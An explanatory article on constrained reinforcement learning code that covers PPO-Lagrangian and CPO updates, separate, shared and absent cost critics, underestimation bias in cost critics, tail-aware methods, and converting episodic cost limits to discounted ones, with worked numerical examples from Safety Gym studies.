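# Cost critics, cost discounting and early termination in constrained reinforcement learning code

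## How constrained reinforcement learning code turns a cost signal into a policy update

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the rule that maps states to actions. It is now usually a neural network whose adjustable parameters, $\theta$, determine the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

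Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal. Besides the reward, the environment gives a cost: a non-negative number that records whether the agent has just done something unsafe, such as driving into a forbidden area. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while its expected cost stays below a limit. The standard formal object for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, builds an ordinary Markov decision process from five parts: the states, the actions, a reward function, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a distribution over starting states. A CMDP keeps all five and adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost the problem reads

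$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $d$ the cost limit.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and run an ordinary algorithm. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can tell before training which multiple corresponds to the desired level of safety. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports this problem with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle and incurred cost when outside a strip of safe ground. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot collected reward but accumulated a lot of cost, while with a coefficient of 5 it kept cost low but never learned to earn any reward.

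### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

Lagrangian methods also subtract a multiple of the cost, but they let the multiple change during training. They look for

$$\max_\theta \min_{\nu \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi_\theta) - \nu\,\bigl(J_c(\pi_\theta) - d\bigr),$$

where $\nu$ is the Lagrange multiplier. While cost exceeds the limit, the inner minimisation pushes $\nu$ up and cost weighs more; once cost falls below the limit, $\nu$ shrinks towards zero. PPO-Lagrangian applies this idea to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm from the company OpenAI. One iteration runs roughly as follows, with comments at the four places where implementations part ways.

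```
run the policy; store state, action, reward, cost, done   # does a violation set done?
predict V_r and V_c for the stored states                 # which network predicts V_c?
A_r = GAE(reward, V_r, γ, λ)
A_c = GAE(cost, V_c, γ_c, λ_c)                            # how strongly does γ_c discount?
rescale A_r and A_c                                       # centre them? divide by what?
ν = max(0, ν + α · (mean episodic cost − d))
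A = A_r − ν · A_c
take several gradient steps on the policy, using A
refit V_r and V_c to the stored rewards and costs
```

The cost enters the program in the first line. In Safety Gym, the 2019 benchmark that Ray and colleagues built, each call to the environment returns an observation, a reward, a flag named `done` that marks the end of the episode, and a dictionary named `info` that contains the cost. Ordinary PPO code doesn't use the cost, so a constrained version must read it from the dictionary and store it in a separate buffer. For their two simpler robots, Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps per batch, or 30 episodes. Their episodes all run to full length whatever the agent does. Other code sets `done` when a violation occurs, so the agent collects no data on what happens afterward.

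Each stored cost belongs to a single step, but the policy update must account for the earlier actions that led to it. Value functions are used for this. The value $V(s)$ is the policy's expected return from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Replacing reward with cost in these definitions gives $V_c$, $Q_c$ and the cost advantage $A_c$. A positive $A_c$ is undesirable because it means that the action leads to more expected future cost than the policy's average in that state.

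The exact functions are unknown, so the code trains networks to approximate them. Achiam's basic recipe uses least squares to fit a network to the sum of rewards observed after each state. The cost critic is the network that does the same for costs. Some implementations make it a separate network, some share layers between it and the reward critic, and some have no cost critic.

Most code then combines predictions and recorded signals by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Written for cost, it starts from the one-step prediction error

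$$\delta^c_t = c_t + \gamma_c V_c(s_{t+1}) - V_c(s_t),$$

which is positive when the step turned out costlier than the critic had predicted. The advantage estimate is a fading sum of these errors:

$$\hat A_{c,t} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma_c \lambda_c)^l \, \delta^c_{t+l}.$$

The reward version has the same form, with $r_t$, $V_r$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. At $\lambda_c = 0$ only the first error remains, so the estimate has little noise but is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda_c = 1$ the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the discounted sum of observed costs minus $V_c(s_t)$, which is noisy but does not depend on the critic's accuracy.

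Suppose an untrained critic predicts zero everywhere and the agent hits an obstacle ten steps after a bad turn. Only the error at the collision is nonzero, so the turn's estimated cost advantage is $(\gamma_c\lambda_c)^{10}$ times the collision cost. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, this factor is about 0.54 for $\lambda_c = 0.95$ and about 0.0009 for $\lambda_c = 0.5$. With a trained critic, $V_c$ rises as soon as the agent turns towards the obstacle, so the error appears at the turn itself. A low $\lambda_c$ therefore does less harm when the cost critic is accurate.

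Schulman and colleagues point out that a $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias only when the value function is inaccurate, whereas a $\gamma$ below 1 biases the gradient even when the value function is perfect. This is because a $\gamma$ below 1 gives almost no weight to consequences much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away. They accept that bias to reduce noise, although their real objective is the undiscounted sum. The same tradeoff applies to $\gamma_c$ whenever the cost that a paper reports is undiscounted.

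A batch may also stop in the middle of an episode. PPO code then ends the sum at the last recorded step and uses $V(s_T)$ to estimate the rest, which is called bootstrapping. If the episode has ended, the code uses zero instead of $V(s_T)$.

Many programs rescale the advantages before using them in the policy update. OpenAI's *Source code for spinup.algos.pytorch.ppo.ppo*, a teaching implementation of plain PPO, subtracts the batch mean from every advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Safety Gym's PPO builds on the same teaching code. Rescaling a single signal mostly sets the size of the update, but when there are both reward and cost signals, it can also change their ratio and therefore the trade-off that $\nu$ is supposed to control.

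The multiplier comes next. Achiam and colleagues give the standard rule as

$$\nu_{k+1} = \bigl(\nu_k + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\bigr)_+,$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and the subscript plus sets negative results to zero. In code, $J_c$ is normally the average cost of the episodes just collected. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of an open-source library, uses a limit of 25, an initial $\nu$ of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035, and hands the update to Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. That last detail alters the rule more than it may seem to. For an episode cost of 50, the plain formula would add $0.035 \times 25 = 0.875$ to $\nu$. Adam's first step is about 0.035, and it would be about 0.035 for an episode cost of 26 as well.

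Achiam describes the plain rule as integral control, which in engineering means responding to the accumulated sum of past errors. The multiplier keeps rising while cost is above the limit, even if cost is already falling, and starts to fall only after cost drops below the limit. This causes overshoot and oscillation, which the thesis damps by adding terms for the current error and its rate of change. The choice of $\alpha$ and the starting value also matters. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, from another library's documentation, warns that large values can lead to low reward and small ones to constraint violations. In experiments by Achiam and colleagues, the four-legged robot roughly met its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and cost began rising too fast for $\nu$ to keep up.

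The multiplier's update compares measured cost with $d$ and uses no critic. Under the plain rule, the multiplier stops changing only where the two are equal, or where $\nu$ is zero and cost is below the limit. So a poor cost critic or an odd discount factor cannot by itself change the level at which cost settles, provided that training settles at all. It can still push the policy in a worse direction, so that the agent spends longer above the limit and gives up more return to get below it. If the direction is bad enough, a larger $\nu$ no longer lowers cost and the multiplier grows without bound. This argument is based on algebra rather than measurements, but it suggests looking for the effects of such choices during training and in the return at least as much as in the final cost.

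The last step updates the policy using the combined advantage $A = A_r - \nu A_c$. Suppose an action has $A_r = 0.5$ and $A_c = 0.2$. At $\nu = 1$, the combined advantage is $0.3$, so the update makes the action more likely. At $\nu = 4$, it is $-0.3$, so the update makes the action less likely. SafePO also divides the combined advantage by $1 + \nu$, which gives $0.15$ and $-0.06$ in these two cases. This keeps the sign and prevents a large multiplier $\nu$ from inflating the update.

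PPO's own contribution is a brake. Its code takes many gradient steps on the same batch, and the batch says less and less about the policy as the policy moves away from the one that collected it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\min\bigl(w_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr)\bigr],$$

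where $w_t$ is the new probability of the recorded action divided by the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding an increase in a good action's probability beyond 20 per cent, or a decrease in a bad one's beyond 20 per cent. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run 1, this version averaged 0.82. The same objective without the clipping averaged −0.39.

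### CPO's linearised constraint

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, carries no multiplier over from one iteration to the next. It starts from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, which maximises the expected advantage under a hard cap $\delta$ on how far the policy may move in one update. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) CPO adds the cost limit as a second condition. For a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$ it solves

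$$\max_{\Delta\theta} \; g^\top \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top \Delta\theta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H \Delta\theta \le \delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the reward objective and $H$ is the curvature of the divergence. The measured excess over the cost limit is $c = J_c(\pi_k) - d$, which is negative when the cost is below the limit. The vector $b$ is the gradient of the cost surrogate, which uses cost advantages to estimate how total cost responds to a change in the policy. So $c + b^\top\Delta\theta$ is a linear prediction of the next policy's excess, and CPO takes the best reward step that keeps this prediction at or below zero.

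The solution points along $H^{-1}(g - \nu^* b)$. This has the same form as the Lagrangian step, except that CPO recomputes $\nu^*$ at each update. If the policy is so far over the cost limit that no allowed step can bring it back under, CPO leaves reward out of that update and moves along $-H^{-1}b$, the direction that lowers estimated cost fastest for the distance moved. In both cases, a line search shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the conditions.

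CPO combines measured cost and critic-based estimates in a single inequality, which makes it sensitive to the size of the cost advantages. If the policy is 10 over the limit and the code overestimates $b$ by a factor of two, the linear model predicts that half the necessary step is enough, and about half the excess remains. An error in the direction of $b$ is worse, because the step towards more reward raises cost by an amount the model doesn't predict, and this can happen at every iteration.

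Achiam and colleagues report that on their more complex robots, $\lambda_c = 1$ led to large overestimates of the constraint gradient and to unsafe steps. They tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1, and chose 0.5, though 0.92 did nearly as well. They report this in an appendix on hyperparameters, without cost figures, so it is good evidence that the choice mattered but gives little indication of how much.

CPO also has a worst-case guarantee that the new policy's discounted cost exceeds $d$ by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With the paper's settings, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, this is roughly $5{,}600\,\epsilon_c$. If each step incurs at most one unit of cost, the discounted total cannot exceed 200 anyway, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon_c$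 is very small. The bound also applies to the exact update, which the practical algorithm only approximates, so experiments are needed to show what CPO achieves in practice.

### The Safety Gym protocol

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO held cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian baseline's cost swung above and below it. In 2019, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, found the reverse on Safety Gym. Much of the later work followed their way of measuring.

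Safety Gym has three simulated robots, called Point, which moves in a plane, Car, which has wheels, and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, at two levels of clutter, which makes 18 environments with constraints. The obstacle layout changes at random with every episode. The cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction, whatever its kind or number, and 0 otherwise. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the cost limit in all the experiments is $d = 25$, so a policy may have unsafe interactions in 2.5 per cent of its steps. The experimenters chose this limit, as the environments have no built-in one, and SafePO's example code uses the same number.

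The protocol defines $J_r$ and $J_c$ as plain sums over the episode, without discounting, where the CPO paper had defined both with a discount. It records three quantities:

- the average return of an episode, which at the end of training measures how well the final policy does the task;
- the average episodic cost, which at the end of training shows whether the final policy keeps to the limit;
- the cost rate, the sum of all costs since training began divided by the number of environment steps.

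Any agent that meets the cost limit ranks above any agent that doesn't. If two agents meet the limit after the same amount of training, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure.

Ray and colleagues concede that the third measure, the cost rate, is open to dispute, but they argue that it suits safe exploration because a lower rate means fewer unsafe events during training, which final cost does not measure. Unlike total cost, the rate also allows comparison between runs of different lengths. It counts every cost rather than only the part above the limit, because, they argue, equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. A natural target for the rate is the cost limit $d$ divided by the episode length, here $25/1000 = 0.025$, since the rate is at most this if the average training episode meets the limit. Over the 10 million steps for which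 Point and Car trained, that target still allows 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues also acknowledge that a run that oscillates wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can average away a bad start.

Their results over all 18 environments, with three random seeds each, appear below as percentages of unconstrained PPO's results. Violation is the amount by which the final episodic cost exceeds the limit.

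| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |

Both Lagrangian methods come close to the cost limit but lose most of the return; on Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return was zero. CPO keeps more than three quarters of the return but leaves well over half of the excess cost in place. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new environments are harder than the old ones. They may well be right, but CPO had also changed. In nearly all its tasks, the 2017 version added a learned prediction of imminent failure to the constrained cost as a safety margin, which the 2019 version left out. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn against taking the results as the best that any of them can do.

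The cost rate and the episodic cost are proportional in this protocol only because every episode has the same length. If the code instead ends an episode at the first violation, an agent that lasts 20 steps on average before it violates has an episodic cost of 1, far below the limit of 25, but a cost rate of 0.05, twice the target.

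## Separate, shared and absent cost critics

Constrained reinforcement learning code usually gets its predictions of future cost in one of three ways:

- One network predicts the discounted sum of the penalised reward, $r - \nu c$. The program has no cost critic and runs ordinary PPO on an altered reward.
- Two separate networks predict future reward and future cost. The program computes $A_r$ and $A_c$ and combines them as $A_r - \nu A_c$.
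- One network body turns the state into a set of features, and two small output layers, called heads, turn those features into a reward prediction and a cost prediction.

OpenAI's safety-starter-agents, the training code that accompanies Safety Gym, lets users choose between one value network and two. With `reward_penalized`, the code subtracts the weighted cost from the reward and fits one value network. With `objective_penalized`, it fits separate value networks for reward and cost and applies the weight in the policy objective. Its PPO-Lagrangian uses `objective_penalized`.

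With perfect critics the choice would make no difference to the advantages. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the value of the penalised reward is

$$V(s) = V_r(s) - \nu V_c(s),$$

and the advantages combine in the same way. This requires reward and cost to have the same discount factor and the same treatment at the end of an episode. A program with a single critic therefore can't give cost its own $\gamma_c$ or $\lambda_c$. It can't run CPO either, because CPO needs the gradient of cost on its own.

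A program can also keep reward and cost separate without a cost critic. With $V_c = 0$ and $\lambda_c = 1$, the cost advantage is the discounted sum of the costs observed after the action. On average this changes the policy in the right direction, but it doesn't subtract the cost expected regardless of the action. If a state leads to about 10 units of cost whatever the agent does, every action there gets a cost advantage near 10 instead of near zero, and the update lowers the probability of whichever action the agent tried. These changes cancel over many samples, but they add noise. Lowering $\lambda_c$ would reduce the noise, but costs more than a few steps away would fade out of the estimate.

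### A moving multiplier and a single critic

Suppose that, from some state, the current policy will collect a discounted reward of $V_r = 50$ and a discounted cost of $V_c = 10$. A single critic should predict 40 for that state when $\nu = 1$ and 30 when $\nu = 2$, even if the policy and the environment stay the same. If $\nu$ rises from 1 to 2, the single critic keeps predicting 40 until the program retrains it. With two separate critics, the predictions of 50 and 10 remain correct, and the program only has to recombine them using the new $\nu$.

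How much this harms the policy depends on $\lambda$. If $\nu$ has risen by $\Delta\nu$ since the last fit, each one-step prediction error in the GAE sum is off by

$$\Delta\nu\,\bigl(\gamma V_c(s_{t+1}) - V_c(s_t)\bigr).$$

For a step from a safe state with $V_c = 0$ into a dangerous one with $V_c = 10$, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\Delta\nu = 1$, the error is 9.9. The predicted cost should lower the estimate by 19.8 but lowers it by only 9.9, because the critic still reflects the old multiplier. Risky moves therefore look better than they should while $\nu$ rises, which happens when the agent is over its limit, and worse while $\nu$ falls. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving an error of $-\Delta\nu\,V_c(s_t)$, which is zero for actions taken in the safe state and $-10$ for actions taken in the dangerous one. This error is the same for every action in a given state,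 so it adds noise without favouring any action on average.

The multiplier's jump from 1 to 2 is large for a single update. With SafePO's learning rate and an episodic cost of 50, the plain multiplier rule takes a step of 0.875, which changes the correct prediction in this example by 8.75, while Adam's first step is about 0.035, which changes it by 0.35. PPO code normally refits its critic after every batch, so an error of 0.35 would probably be indistinguishable from noise in the fit. The case against a single critic is therefore strongest for programs whose multiplier changes quickly.

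Runs with a fixed weight help isolate this problem because their target doesn't move with $\nu$. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, the four-legged robot did badly at both fixed weights, incurring too much cost at 1 and earning no reward at 5. A critic lagging behind a changing multiplier can't have caused either failure. The comparison is a good reason to learn the weight, but it doesn't show how many critics a learned weight needs.

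### Evidence from off-policy agents

Off-policy algorithms keep data from earlier policies in a replay buffer and reuse it. If the buffer stores $r - \nu c$, each entry keeps the multiplier $\nu$ that applied when the agent collected it, even after $\nu$ changes. The program should store reward and cost separately and apply the current $\nu$ when it draws a batch. Even then, a single critic's target changes with $\nu$. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins, 2023) gives this as the reason for training separate reward and cost networks.

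The experiments begin with fixed cost weights, so each agent learns the value of one combined reward. Two of the agents, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, are standard off-policy algorithms that train a critic $Q(s,a)$ and move the policy towards the actions with the highest $Q$. The third, the paper's own OPAC², makes a sampled action more likely in proportion to its estimated advantage. On the most cluttered Safety Gym tasks, SAC and TD3 generally failed to perform adequately, and they did worse at the larger of two cost weights. Resetting their networks every 200,000 steps helped, but often not enough to match OPAC².

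Markowitz and colleagues trace the failures to errors in $Q$. Training a policy to maximise predicted value also leads it to exploit the critic's errors, and when the reward contains both gains and penalties, those errors distort one more than the other. Across 24 combinations of robot, task, obstacles and penalty, SAC and TD3 performed as well as OPAC² only where they balanced cost against reward early in training much as OPAC² did. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. OPAC² also learned from a single combined signal and did well, so a critic of penalised reward can work when the penalty weight is fixed. In these runs, the policy update seems to have mattered more than whether cost had its own critic.

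In the constrained runs, the agents learned the weight, and every agent had separate networks for reward and cost. The cost target was half the cost that a TRPO agent accumulated when trained without regard to cost. All the methods reached the target, and OPAC² earned the most reward in every environment, over five random seeds. It matched the best on-policy results with roughly one-fiftieth of the data. These results don't measure what the separate networks contributed, because no constrained agent was trained without them.

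An appendix includes experiments that vary the cost critic. Adding a second cost network to SAC and TD3 raised reward in every comparison, by varying amounts, while the cost curves stayed similar. This would be expected if the multiplier holds cost at the target with either critic, because a better cost critic would then improve reward instead of lowering cost.

### Reward and cost heads on one network

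A shared body avoids the moving target just as two networks do, since each head predicts its own signal and the program applies $\nu$ afterwards. It brings a different difficulty. The usual loss is

$$L = (V_r - \hat R)^2 + w\,(V_c - \hat C)^2,$$

where $\hat R$ and $\hat C$ are the targets for future reward and future cost and $w$ is a weight, often 1. Both terms send gradients into the same body. If the reward predictions are typically off by 10 and the cost predictions by 1, and the heads have weights of similar size, the reward term pulls about ten times as hard on the features.

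Rare costs make the imbalance worse. An agent that exactly meets the Safety Gym limit has 25 unsafe steps in 1,000. In most other states the correct cost prediction may be close to zero, and only a few samples show what comes before a collision. The body could then learn features that locate the goal well but represent the distance to the nearest obstacle poorly. A cost head using these features would fail to predict the rise in expected cost when the agent turns towards an obstacle.

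The loss produces unequal gradients, which may make the cost predictions worse, depending on the size of the network and how much the reward and cost predictions have in common. Sharing could also improve the cost predictions. A robot's speed and heading matter for both reward and cost, and the shared layers may learn to represent them from frequent rewards long before there are enough collisions to learn from. A larger $w$ or rescaled targets would reduce the imbalance but add another setting to choose and report.

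Whether the code uses one optimiser or several matters much more for a shared body than for separate networks. Safety-starter-agents minimises the sum of the two value losses with one Adam optimiser, but its networks share no weights. Adam scales each weight's step by that weight's own gradient history, so two Adam optimisers with the same settings would make the same updates. The choice does affect separate networks if the code clips their combined gradient to a maximum norm, because a spike in the reward critic's gradient then shrinks the cost critic's step too.

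When the reward and cost critics share a body, using one Adam optimiser for both losses gives different updates from using one per loss. If a weight in the body receives a gradient of 10 from the reward loss and 0.1 from the cost loss in every batch, a single optimiser scales the sum, 10.1, to a step of roughly the learning rate, and cost contributes about 1 per cent of that step. With separate optimisers, each optimiser scales its own gradient, so the two steps are about the same size. Cost then influences the body as much as reward does, but the noise in the cost gradient also has more influence. In a paper, the description "a shared critic trained with Adam" could mean either arrangement.

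### One network for many constraints

The case for sharing is stronger with many constraints. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and one output has about 92,000 weights. Ten such networks have about 919,000 in total, while one network with ten heads has about 94,000.

*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) uses a multi-head cost critic, in which one network predicts all the costs. A separate network predicts reward, so a large reward signal cannot dominate the features used to predict costs. The paper trains walking controllers in simulation for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, under 11 constraints. Six constraints limit the probability of an undesirable event, such as body contact with the ground or a joint leaving its permitted range. The other five limit an average, such as how fast the feet slide during contact.

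The method adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective for each constraint instead of using a Lagrange multiplier. This penalty grows steeply as expected cost approaches its limit and has almost no gradient when cost is far below it. The policy may start outside the limits, where the barrier is undefined, so the code temporarily loosens each violated limit to just above the current cost and tightens it again as the policy improves.

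In simulation, all seven robots met their constraints. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from Raibo, one of the four-legged robots, the measured costs for joint position, velocity and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, each below the limit of 0.025. The controllers needed only three reward terms, while earlier work on legged robots used six to 14.

Costs that share a network can still differ in scale. Raibo's average costs in simulation ran from 0.001 for one constraint to 0.32 for another. If the prediction errors differ by the same factor, the squared errors differ by a factor of about 100,000, and unless the code rescales its targets, the small costs have almost no influence on the shared features. This may do little harm here, because the barrier has almost no gradient for a constraint that the policy meets comfortably. It would matter more if a rare, small cost were also the one closest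 to its limit. The robots met their constraints, so one cost network can be good enough for a demanding task, but this result alone doesn't show how independent networks would have done.

### Why cost critics predict too little

Dedicated cost critics can also systematically underestimate cost. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared cost critics' predictions with the true discounted cost, which they estimated by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes. The predictions were too low throughout training in several environments, both for CPO and for PID Lagrangian, a method whose multiplier also responds to the current error and its rate of change.

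Their explanation starts from the fact that a minimum over noisy estimates is too low on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_a \bigl(Q_c(s,a) + \varepsilon_a\bigr)\Bigr] \le \min_a Q_c(s,a).$$

If two actions each have a true cost of 10, and a critic's estimate for each is independently off by $+2$ or $-2$ with equal probability, the errors average zero. But in three cases out of four at least one estimate is 8, so the smaller of the two averages 9. With four actions it averages 8.25. An algorithm that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost and uses that estimate as its next training target passes this underestimate back to earlier states. Reward critics overestimate for the same reason, because the algorithm takes a maximum instead of a minimum.

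The argument fits Q-learning exactly. A result from the paper that introduced TD3 extends it to policies that follow the gradient of a learned $Q_c$. It fits CPO and PID Lagrangian less well, because their cost critics learn from the costs that the policy incurred and their training targets contain no minimum. Selection can still contribute to the bias, as the policy drifts towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The bias could also come from lag, because a new network predicts values near zero while an untrained robot often runs into obstacles. The measurements establish the bias but do not separate these causes.

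The effect of a cost critic's bias on the policy depends on which states are biased. If the critic predicts 5 units too little in every state, each one-step prediction error in GAE changes by only $(1-\gamma_c) \times 5$, or 0.05 at $\gamma_c = 0.99$. If it predicts 5 units too little in dangerous states and is right elsewhere, the estimated cost of moving from a safe state to a dangerous one is 4.95 units too low. A plot of the average bias doesn't show which states are biased.

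The correction that Gao and colleagues propose, called MICE, therefore targets dangerous states. It keeps a memory of states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. For each new state $s$, it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes an extra cost,

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{l_i^2 + \xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001,$$

where $l_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour after a random projection that shortens the state vector. A state that coincides with all ten neighbours gets 3.16, a state at distance 0.1 from each gets 0.95 and one at distance 1 gets 0.1. The code then normalises these values and trains the critic on $c + \beta c^I$ instead of $c$.

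The factor $\beta$ rises when the critic underestimates the observed discounted cost and falls when it overestimates it. The update rule also multiplies $\beta$ by $\gamma^n$ at the $n$-th update. If the rule is applied exactly as written, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and no remaining bias, about 15 per cent of the initial $\beta$ is left after 20 updates and almost none after 50. The proof that the corrected critic converges to the true cost relies on this decay and covers only critics that store a separate value for every state and action.

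Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four speed-limited running tasks, with a cost limit of 25, ten million steps and six random seeds. The bias moved close to zero, and MICE violated the limit less than the CPO and PID Lagrangian methods it builds on, with similar or better return in most cases. The paper shows these results as learning curves without a table of values, so the improvement is hard to quantify. A simpler fix, borrowed from TD3, trains two cost critics and uses the larger prediction. On two navigation tasks, it reduced the bias but did not remove it, and cost stayed higher than with MICE.

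The more accurate critic may not be the reason for MICE's fewer violations, because the extra cost also enters the constraint. In the CPO version, the policy has to keep its predicted ordinary cost below $d - I$, where $I$ is the expected discounted sum of the extra costs. This lowers the effective limit, which reduces violations however accurate the critic is.

In one ablation, Gao and colleagues replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Return fell, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. So a uniform extra cost doesn't have the same effect, and applying the extra cost to states near earlier violations seems to matter. A run with the ordinary critic and a suitably lowered limit would have been a more direct control.

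### Predicting the tail of cost

Even a perfect critic of expected cost doesn't measure how cost varies between episodes. A policy that incurs 20 units in every episode has the same average as one that incurs none in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in the tenth. Both meet an average limit of 25, but the second reaches eight times that limit in one episode out of ten.

One response is to predict the distribution of future cost. WCSAC, a 2021 variant of soft actor-critic, approximates this distribution with a normal curve and constrains the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the worst tenth of episodes, this average is 20 for the steady policy and 200 for the erratic one. But a normal curve with the erratic policy's mean of 20 and standard deviation of 60 gives only about 125. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement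 Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to WCSAC, arguing that a normal curve can badly misjudge rare, very costly episodes.

Their method, EVO, keeps an ordinary critic of mean cost and adds a safety margin from a separate model of the tail. It collects the sampled costs that exceed the mean and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excess. Under broad conditions, this family of curves approximates the part of a distribution that lies beyond a high threshold. With fitted scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$, the margin is

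$$m = \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\Bigl[\bigl(1 - u/p\bigr)^{-\xi} - 1\Bigr],$$

where $p$ is the share of samples above the mean and $u$ sets how far into the tail the constraint reaches. With $p = 0.4$, $u = 0.2$, $\sigma = 10$ and $\xi = 0.2$, the margin is about 7.4. Under a limit of 25, the policy must then keep its mean cost below about 17.6, and if the fit is right, about 80 per cent of episodes stay within the limit.

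Two details weaken EVO's link to the tail of the cost distribution. EVO adjusts $u$ by comparing mean cost with the limit $d$, so the margin shrinks whenever the mean is below $d$, however heavy the tail. To get more extreme samples, it also takes costs from older policies and multiplies each by the ratio of the new action probability to the old one. This correction is valid for estimating a mean, but when fitting a tail it changes the cost values being fitted. For example, a cost of 30 with a ratio of 2 enters the fit as 60, which may never have occurred.

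Gao and colleagues score each method by dividing its average return over training by the share of episodes that violate the limit plus a small constant, and they normalise the scores within each task. EVO scored highest on seven of eight tasks. On one of the navigation tasks, it scored 0.267 and CPO scored 0.169. WCSAC beat CPO on four tasks and lost to it on the other four, so predicting a distribution gave no reliable advantage, although the two algorithms differ in much more than their critics.

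The score also favours any method that keeps a margin. A CMDP only requires the mean cost to stay within the limit of 25, but an agent whose mean cost is exactly 25 exceeds it in about half of its episodes if costs are spread evenly around the mean. EVO's advantage over CPO may therefore come from the margin as much as from the tail model. In an ablation that replaced the fitted tail with a constant quantile, the agent still met the limit but earned less reward. This suggests that a margin is enough to keep cost down, and that the fitted tail helps to keep the margin from being larger than necessary.

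## Discounting cost while reporting it undiscounted

Even a cost critic that made no errors would predict a different quantity from the one in most results tables. The critic learns discounted cost,

$$J_c^{\gamma}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma_c^{\,t}\, c_t\Bigr],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in the episode. The cost discount factor $\gamma_c$ makes each cost count for a little less than the same cost one step earlier. Episodic cost, the number that papers usually report, is the same sum with $\gamma_c = 1$. The theory behind an algorithm often puts the limit on the discounted sum, as Achiam and colleagues do for CPO, while Safety Gym's limit of 25 applies to the plain one.

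The two sums can differ greatly. An agent that incurs 25 unit costs in an episode of 1,000 steps has an episodic cost of 25, regardless of when they occur. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, its discounted cost is about 22.2 if they all fall in the first 25 steps, 2.5 if they fall evenly over the episode and 0.001 if they all fall in the last 25 steps.

### Converting the cost limit

A program that holds a discounted prediction to an episodic limit has to convert the limit first. Suppose that expected cost is the same at every step. An agent that exactly meets the episodic limit $d$ then incurs $d/T$ per step, and summing the geometric series gives its discounted cost:

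$$d_{\text{disc}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma_c^{\,t}\,\frac{d}{T} = \frac{d}{T}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma_c^{\,T}}{1-\gamma_c}.$$

For $d = 25$, $T = 1000$ and $\gamma_c = 0.99$, the converted limit is 2.5. Keeping the limit at 25 would let the agent incur ten times as much cost, about 250 per episode, or one unsafe step in four. Other discount factors give the following values.

| $\gamma_c$ | Converted limit | Episodic cost allowed by an unconverted limit of 25 |
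|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | no restriction |
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 250 |
| 0.995 | 5.0 | 126 |
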